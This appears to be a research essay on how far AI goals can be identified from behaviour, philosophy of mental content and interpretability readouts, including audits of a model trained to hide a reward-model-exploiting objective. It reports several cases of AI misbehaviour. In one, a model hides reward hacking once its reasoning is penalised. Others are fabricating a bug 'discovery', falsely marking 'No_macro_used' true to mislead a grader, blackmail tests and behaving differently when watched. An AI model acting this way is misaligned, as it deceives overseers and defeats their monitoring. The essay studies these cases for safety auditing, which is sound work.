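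The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections that Fodor raised in 1984. One is that there is no clear point at which a creature stops learning. This objection doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent, because its training ended at a known step.

Fodor's other objection is more serious. If the animal had seen a fox just before it finished learning, the fox would have triggered the same state, so we could equally say that the animal had learned "dog or fox". Similarly, if the coin in the last training level had been halfway along, the agent would probably have run past it. Dretske's theory is supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's intentions, so it doesn't help to reply that the researchers meant the agent to learn about coins. The timing of the imagined change also matters. If enough moved coins had appeared earlier in training, the agent would have learned to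 seek coins, as the 2% experiment shows.

### What the reward selected

Some theories based on selection favour the coin as the agent's goal. Running right led to reward only because there was a coin at the end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a similar case that Dretske discussed in 1986. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The internal magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are correct and the bacteria are just unlucky. Selection for finding low oxygen was also selection for following the field, so it doesn't settle which description is correct. Similarly, training the CoinRun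 agent to reach the coin also trained it to reach the right-hand end, so the training doesn't settle which of the two was its goal.

Dretske's solution was that a state has definite content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. The CoinRun agent could not do this once its weights were fixed, which would support the view that there was no settled fact about its goal. But this requirement seems too strict, because it would also deny definite content to animals' innate perceptual states.

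Ruth Millikan instead asks what had to be true for a response to do its job in the usual way. For the CoinRun agent, there had to be a coin at the end of the level. If we apply her approach to goals, the agent was seeking the coin all along.

Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called the kimu is a good reason to doubt this answer. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu don't desire the sight of red, because being away from predators is what helped them survive. But they look for red. In the same way, the coin explains why training made the agent run right, but it doesn't follow that the agent was trying to reach the coin. A goal should help us predict what an agent will do, and if we had assumed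 the agent's goal was the coin, we would have predicted its behavior wrongly once the coin moved.

### Plus and quus

If an agent's dispositions determine its goal, the answer is the right-hand end, or just going right. Kripke gives the standard argument against relying on dispositions in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

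x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the sums you have ever done fit both rules. Kripke asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

A similar rule for the agent, "Go to the coin if it is at the right-hand end, and otherwise go to the right-hand end," fits all the training levels and most of what the agent did later, so even the tests with moved coins don't rule out every goal that mentions coins.

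You could answer the sceptic by saying that you were disposed to say 125. Kripke replies that a person's dispositions are finite, whereas addition applies to numbers too long for anyone to add. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone often forgets to carry the 1, we don't conclude that they mean something else by "plus". So we can't work out which answer is correct from what a person is disposed to say.

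The point about finite dispositions is weaker for the agent. It sees images with a limited number of pixels, so there are only finitely many possible screens, and its weights determine how it responds to each one. But the point about mistakes still applies, because we could not tell from even a complete list of the agent's responses which ones were errors. If the agent's goal were to do whatever it does, it would succeed even when it fell into lava.

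Some descriptions of the goal are still better than others. Bergman says that content should set a standard that a state can fail to meet, make sense of the behaviour the state produces, and match the conditions the state indicates. "The coin" sets a standard but makes little sense of an agent that runs past coins. "Going right" makes sense of most of what the agent did, and falling into lava still counts as a failure. So even before the coin moved, the agent's goal seems to have had more to do with going right than with the coin. There may be no settled fact about whether "go right", "get as far right as possible" or another similar description is exactly correct.

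### Looking inside a maze-solving network

Researchers can also look for states inside a network that track the object it was rewarded for reaching. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using another agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent was trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 area at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

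The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. They concluded that the agent had several goals and that the maze affected which one it pursued.

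About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They tested these channels in two ways:

- They replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it did so in only 11%.
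- They set one activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than these changes did, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

This is good evidence that the network represented the cheese's location and used it to choose moves. Someone who saw only the agent's training runs would have struggled to distinguish this from a habit of going to the top right. But the researchers identified the channels by comparing mazes with the cheese in different places, so they still needed cases that separate the two goals. Looking inside the network could let researchers test such cases without letting the agent act.

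The meaning of the channels is also still unclear. When the researchers changed one activation, the agent went to a place with no cheese. This result is consistent with two interpretations. The channel could mean "the cheese is here", in which case the researchers gave the agent a false belief, or "go here", in which case they changed its goal.

### What if the agent could speak?

Suppose the CoinRun agent could talk, and we asked it during training what its goal was. If it had learned to talk from people's descriptions of the game, it would probably say "the coin". If it would say this with probability 0.95 whichever goal it had, the fraction in Bayes' rule would again be 1, and its answer would give us no evidence about which goal it had.

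Rewarding the agent for correct answers may not solve this problem. Friedl and colleagues compare an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both agents earn the same reward. The researchers prove that feedback based only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. An evaluator who wrongly believed the agent was seeking the coin could teach it to say so.

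The proof covers questions about the agent's environment, though questions about its goals raise a similar problem. It shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed, and dishonesty may still be unlikely. It also assumes that the agent and its developers agree on what each question refers to, but we can't take that agreement for granted when we ask whether a state means "coin" or "right-hand end".

It would be more useful to ask the agent what it would do if the coin were halfway along the level. If it had access to its own dispositions, it might correctly predict that it would run past the coin, even before anyone had built such a level. We could then build the level and check. If the agent said it would take the coin but then ran past it, it would have been wrong about its behaviour, although it could still claim that it had wanted the coin and failed to notice it.

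### Language-model agents

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a prompt, but habits from training can still affect what it does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could reach a goal square in a grid. When it needed a key to open a door in its path, it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent by rewarding it only for opening chests, and it too went out of its way to collect keys, even when it had more than it could use.

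Arghal and colleagues also used a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of its inefficient moves would have been efficient if that map had been accurate. This matters for the CoinRun agent because an agent with the right goal can still go to the wrong place if it is wrong about where things are. But the reconstructed maps were blurry, and changing activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it's unclear whether the model used the information the probe found.

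Better causal evidence comes from a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave it lists of small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, whose combined output represented the next task. They took this output just before the model began the code for a task and fed it into a separate run of the same model, which described the task correctly over 90% of the time. When they inserted the output while the model was processing a program in another language, the model carried out the same task in about 87% of cases. This transfer between languages is good evidence that the output represented the task and not particular words of code.

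The model seems to keep rereading its goal from the prompt instead of holding it in one lasting state. When the researchers made a wider set of 250 heads read from a different task list, the model switched to a task from that list about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that rereading a goal in this way counts as having one on some philosophical accounts, but not on those that require a single lasting state.

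Anyone can read a prompt that helps set a model's goal, but the prompt can be ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels. If it says "Go to the coin at the end of the level" and the coin is halfway along, rereading the prompt before every move wouldn't settle whether the model should go to the coin or to the end.

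## A model trained to hide its objective: checking stated goals

Researchers learned what the CoinRun agent was pursuing only by moving the coin. Marks and colleagues (2025) instead chose an objective first, trained a language model to pursue it and keep it secret, and asked auditors to identify it. Because they knew the objective, they could check the auditors' answers, which nobody can do for the goals of an ordinary model.

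The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, the network whose ratings guide a chatbot's training on human feedback. A reward model only approximates people's preferences, so it sometimes gives high scores to answers that nobody would want. A chatbot that aims for high scores will exploit these errors.

### An invented study from Oxford

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Marks and colleagues trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku:

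1. They added invented documents to its pretraining text. These discussed a fictional paper, supposedly by researchers at the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases found in all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others could hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases when it talked to users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

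The first stage alone could teach a model about the biases without giving it the goal of exploiting them. The second stage was meant to add that goal and train the model to hide it.

Marks and colleagues then tested whether teams could discover the objective. Some teams could only talk to the model (black-box access), while others could study its internal states (white-box access). Asking the model about its goals was unlikely to be enough, because it had been trained to hide them. The audits of this model that succeeded before 2026 depended on access to its training data.

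Even some audits that seemed to work by looking inside the model depended on access to the invented documents. Bricken and colleagues had AI agents audit the model using sparse autoencoders. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included those documents and failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an autoencoder used this way is just a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

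### Audits without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. They trained these and a new set of sparse autoencoders on general text that didn't include the invented documents. For the auditor, they used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model had no knowledge of the original experiment.

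Agents that could read the text descriptions identified the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the model's activations throughout the reply. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for biased reward models.

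Training data was still useful to agents that searched the right part of it. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse, apparently because they expected the problem to come from the later training stages and mostly searched there.

The successful readouts need careful interpretation because the verbaliser, the model that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the model under audit and so had also learned about the Oxford study. When it received an activation related to chocolate, it might have added the study from what it had already learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the result as training the verbaliser to bring out knowledge that the audited model already had. The readouts show that the audited model had learned about the biases, but they are weaker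 evidence that a particular activation was about them.

The difference between layers is some evidence against the idea that the verbaliser relied only on memory. The successful readouts used activations from just before the middle of the network. Verbalisers trained on activations from two thirds of the way through often named particular biases but didn't mention reward models. These verbalisers were also copies of the audited model, so we would expect them to mention reward models too if memory were the whole explanation.

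The J-lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, avoids this problem because it doesn't use a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test on the same hidden-objective model with three kinds of prompt. Some were unrelated to the biases, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Some gave the model a chance to act on a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Others asked the model about itself. The researchers read the J-lens at the start of each reply and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words.

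Both words appeared consistently with all three kinds of prompt, and most often when the model had a chance to act on a bias. Neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The words appeared even with a multiplication problem, where neither the question nor the answer has anything to do with reward models.

### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has the model from before its last round of training can look for what changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, give both models the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

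Δ = h(trained model) − h(original model)

They then asked the verbaliser to describe Δ. This only makes sense if its descriptions respect subtraction, so they first tested it on word arithmetic. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had the verbaliser describe the result. When they took the activations at the words themselves, the expected answer appeared in 80–87% of the descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did.

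Next they used models trained to play Taboo, each with its own secret word. Describing the difference between each model and its original revealed the secret word in most cases. The most informative activations came before the user's message, so an auditor could learn what a model was hiding before the model had written anything. The method was less successful at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. It detected them better than a method that used only their outputs, but not as well as the best existing techniques.

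### Representing reward and wanting it

None of these readouts shows that a model wants reward. A model that wants a high score and one that has merely read about reward models could both have a state about reward, with the same content but a different attitude toward it. A Taboo model even has to represent its secret word in order to avoid saying it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored the audits in a way that reflects this limit. An agent won if its report established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so an agent could win without showing that the model cared about its score.

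Examining a model that had been trained on the documents, but not trained to act on them, would help separate knowledge of an objective from the objective itself. *Verbalizable Representations* includes this kind of comparison for another model, which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained first on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. For the comparison, the researchers gave the model from each stage 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, and made its reply begin with "I". They then counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the J-lens readout.

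These words hardly ever appeared in a version of the model without the documents. They were common after the documents alone, and became more common after the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent. But before reinforcement learning, the words could simply show that the model had recently read a great deal about deception. The documents may also have already given it some inclination to cheat, and the readout looks much the same in both cases.

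Even when a word does describe something happening at that moment, it doesn't identify the model's part in it. "Fake" appeared in the J-lens readout in three quite different situations:

- Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. "Fake" appeared with "injection" and "fraud", as if the model had recognised the results as a trick.
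- Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, and "fake" seemed to be about the scenario.
- Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared as it wrote the word "add".

The model was planning a deception only in the last case, but an alarm that responded to the word would have gone off in all three. The first case was not entirely innocent, though, because Claude then ignored the search results and reported research progress it had made up.

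An audit of Opus 4.6 included a case similar to the opening one, in which a tool returned 492. The model silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one, and "hiding" appeared in the readout before the wrong answer had come back. The researchers attribute this to the instructions, which described the tool's output as private. The model had nothing of its own to hide at that point, so "hiding" was apparently about a rule it had been given.

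A model can also represent a bad action because it is deciding against that action. Just before Sonnet 4.5 replied in the blackmail test, its readout included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model never attempted blackmail in the test's ordinary runs.

### Logging a system's beliefs and desires

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious readout called thought logging, which would list a system's most important propositional attitudes over time. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as believing or wanting, towards something that could be true or false. In his example, a chess program's log records that it wants to win, thinks a certain queen move will probably do it, and therefore wants to make that move.

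A log for the hidden-objective model might look like this when somebody asks for banana bread:

- Belief: reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.
- Goal: get a high score.
- Goal: put chocolate in the banana bread.

A model that had only read about the Oxford study might have this log instead:

- Belief: reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.
- Goal: give the user a good recipe.
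- Goal: leave out the chocolate, since the user didn't ask for it.

The concepts of reward, recipes and chocolate appear in both models, so a list of active concepts could be identical even though one model is exploiting a known error and the other is resisting it.

Chalmers thinks existing methods can supply only parts of such a log. Feng and colleagues have built probes that recover whole propositions, for example that Greg lives in Italy, by matching each name in a text to a country. But these probes detect belief-like states, not goals. Researchers also need examples where they already know the right answer to train a probe, and they rarely have these for a model's goals. A deliberately implanted objective gives them one such example, though a probe that detects it might not detect a goal that arose by accident.

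A tool that reads activations can also miss a goal that nothing in the current conversation has brought up. People have most of their beliefs and desires even when they aren't thinking about them. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would store these inactive attitudes in its weights, while active ones would appear in its activations. The hidden-objective model was an easy case because "reward" and "bias" appeared even when someone asked it to multiply.

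### The case for watching behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that better internal tools won't be enough to fill in the log. Part of their argument is that people can act on a claim they merely accept, without believing it. An engineer might design a bridge on the assumption that it will carry twice its usual traffic, without believing that it ever will. If a probe finds a claim in a model's activations and shows that it affects the output, that result is consistent with either belief or acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to the next, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

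Friedman and Duede make a similar point about desire. Goldstein and Levinstein had suggested that our perfect access to a language model's internal states can make up for having less behavioural evidence than we do for people. Friedman and Duede suspect that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Wanting something includes doing what you think will bring it about, noticing information that bears on it, and attending to reasons for having it. We find out whether a system does these things by putting it in different situations. Researchers can vary a language model's instructions, the user's request, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

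The model might add chocolate to banana bread because it wants high scores and believes chocolate raises them. It might instead want to please users and believe people like chocolate, or it might add chocolate out of habit, with no further aim. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor could convince the model that reward models now give chocolate lower scores. The model should then stop adding chocolate if it wants high scores, but continue if it is acting out of habit.

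The five biases left out of the second stage of training would provide another test because, as with the CoinRun agent, an auditor learns most from situations that training did not cover. A model that pursues high scores and remembers the whole list has a reason to show these five biases, while a model that learned only 47 separate habits does not.

The disagreement with Chalmers is smaller than it first seems. On the accounts he describes, a system wants something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true, so behaviour is already part of what the log records. He also lets an interpreter use facts about what the system would do under other conditions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to start. Internal readouts seem to me better for suggesting which goals to test for, and behaviour for deciding whether the model has them. Few auditors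 would think of reward-model bias from one chocolate cake recipe.

But behaviour can mislead an auditor too. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. In the blackmail test, Claude started attempting blackmail only after researchers removed internal states related to the scenario being fake. An auditor who relied on the ordinary runs would have missed this. Some situations may also be impossible to stage safely, such as one where the model really could take control of a company's computers.

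### What happens when training reaches the report

If behaviour can't settle everything, an auditor would like to trust what the model says. How far the auditor can do so depends on how developers trained the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

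During that run, the use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was improving a little, or a lot if they only searched for hacking-related words.

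In a comparable run that hid the model's reasoning from the training process, Google found that the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run.

Some models' reasoning may be misleading even without such a penalty. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

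Training can also make a model's reports more accurate. Li and colleagues taught Qwen to predict how hints affected its answers, and they could reward true predictions because they could remove the hint and see what changed. In Google's run, the model earned more reward by not admitting to a shortcut, whether or not it had taken one, so training rewarded the report's content rather than its accuracy. Developers can seldom check whether a model's stated goals are true, so they always run some risk of rewarding the answer they would like to hear.

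The training on honest reflection in *Verbalizable Representations* falls somewhere in between. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, sometimes after it had already done something wrong, and trained it on reflections that drew on the principles in Anthropic's constitution for its models. The J-space results showed that the model became more honest in its work even when nobody asked it to reflect.

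This is encouraging. The training seems to have made the model's claims to be honest true more often, but it also made them less useful to an auditor trying to tell a good model from a bad one, because a model that had learned only the words would say the same thing. After such training, the model's behavior when nobody has asked it to reflect is better evidence.

### How much is agreement worth?

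Suppose an auditor has two sources of evidence about whether a model has a hidden objective, such as the model's own report and a probe. Each source is right 80% of the time, whether or not the hidden objective exists, and their mistakes are independent. Before consulting them, the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a hidden objective.

If one source indicates a hidden objective, that is four times as likely when there is one (0.8) as when there isn't (0.2). So each such result multiplies the odds by 4, and if both sources agree:

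odds = 1 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If the sources disagree, one multiplies the odds by 4 and the other divides them by 4, so the auditor ends with the same odds she started with (1 × 4 × ¼ = 1).

Now suppose someone trained the probe to reproduce the model's reports, and it does so perfectly. It will agree with the report even when the report is wrong, so its agreement adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the probe copies the report half the time and otherwise classifies independently, agreement raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

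The starting odds also matter. If only one model in 100 has a hidden objective, two independent sources that both indicate one raise the odds from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of about 14%. That would be well worth investigating, but the model would still probably not have a hidden objective.

Sources are rarely as independent as this calculation assumes. Some of the J-lens's agreement with a model's reports comes from the way researchers built the lens. The verbaliser in the 2026 audit began as a copy of the audited model, so it could share that model's mistaken beliefs. The invented documents are a much more independent check because they are in the training data regardless of what any model says about them, but they show only what the model had read.

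A source may also be better at detecting a goal than at ruling one out. Suppose 99% of models with no hidden objective deny having one, as do 97% of models trained to conceal one, and the rest admit to it. A denial then multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, while an admission multiplies them by 0.03/0.01, or 3. An auditor can therefore learn something from an admission while almost ignoring denials.

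### What an auditor can conclude from a disagreement

The most worrying disagreement occurs when a model denies having a hidden goal but a readout of its internal states is full of words like "reward" and "bias". The auditor can conclude that the model represents those things and that it is worth testing how they affect its behavior. If the model stops adding chocolate to recipes as soon as chocolate is no longer rewarded, she has good reason to think the denial was false.

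The model's denial may not have been a lie, because the model might have had no access to its own goal. The J-lens picks out states that the model can generally put into words, so if the goal appears there, ignorance is a less likely explanation for the denial. If researchers could find the goal only with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, an honest mistake would be more plausible.

A model might instead admit to a goal that no tool can find. Sometimes the admission will be role-play, but the hidden-objective model shows how easily a tool can miss something. The sparse autoencoders detected the chocolate but not the reason for it. The logit lens, an older relative of the J-lens, found neither "reward" nor "bias" at the positions where the J-lens found both. An admission is therefore worth testing against the model's behaviour, even if the tools find no internal evidence of the goal.

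Timing can explain some of these cases. If an auditor asks afterwards whether the model was trying to please a grader, the model can reread the conversation and work out an answer it hadn't reached while acting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer readouts to follow-up questions. When the model says yes but readouts from the time it acted show no sign of this, the auditor can't assume that either is wrong, because the model may have reached its answer only later.

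Two tools may also give different results because they describe different stages of the model's processing. The verbalisers trained near the middle of the network mentioned reward models, and those trained later in the network mentioned particular biases. Both could be right if the model first represents the general idea and then the specific thing it is about to do. An auditor should treat such a difference as a contradiction only if both tools were reading the same activation.

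A disagreement between what a model says and what it has done is usually the easiest to resolve. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. Anyone who reads the script can see that this is false, without any theory of what the model's internal states mean. The auditors needed the readouts only as evidence of why the line was there. They suggested it was meant to mislead a grader, but this is still a hypothesis about what the model wanted.
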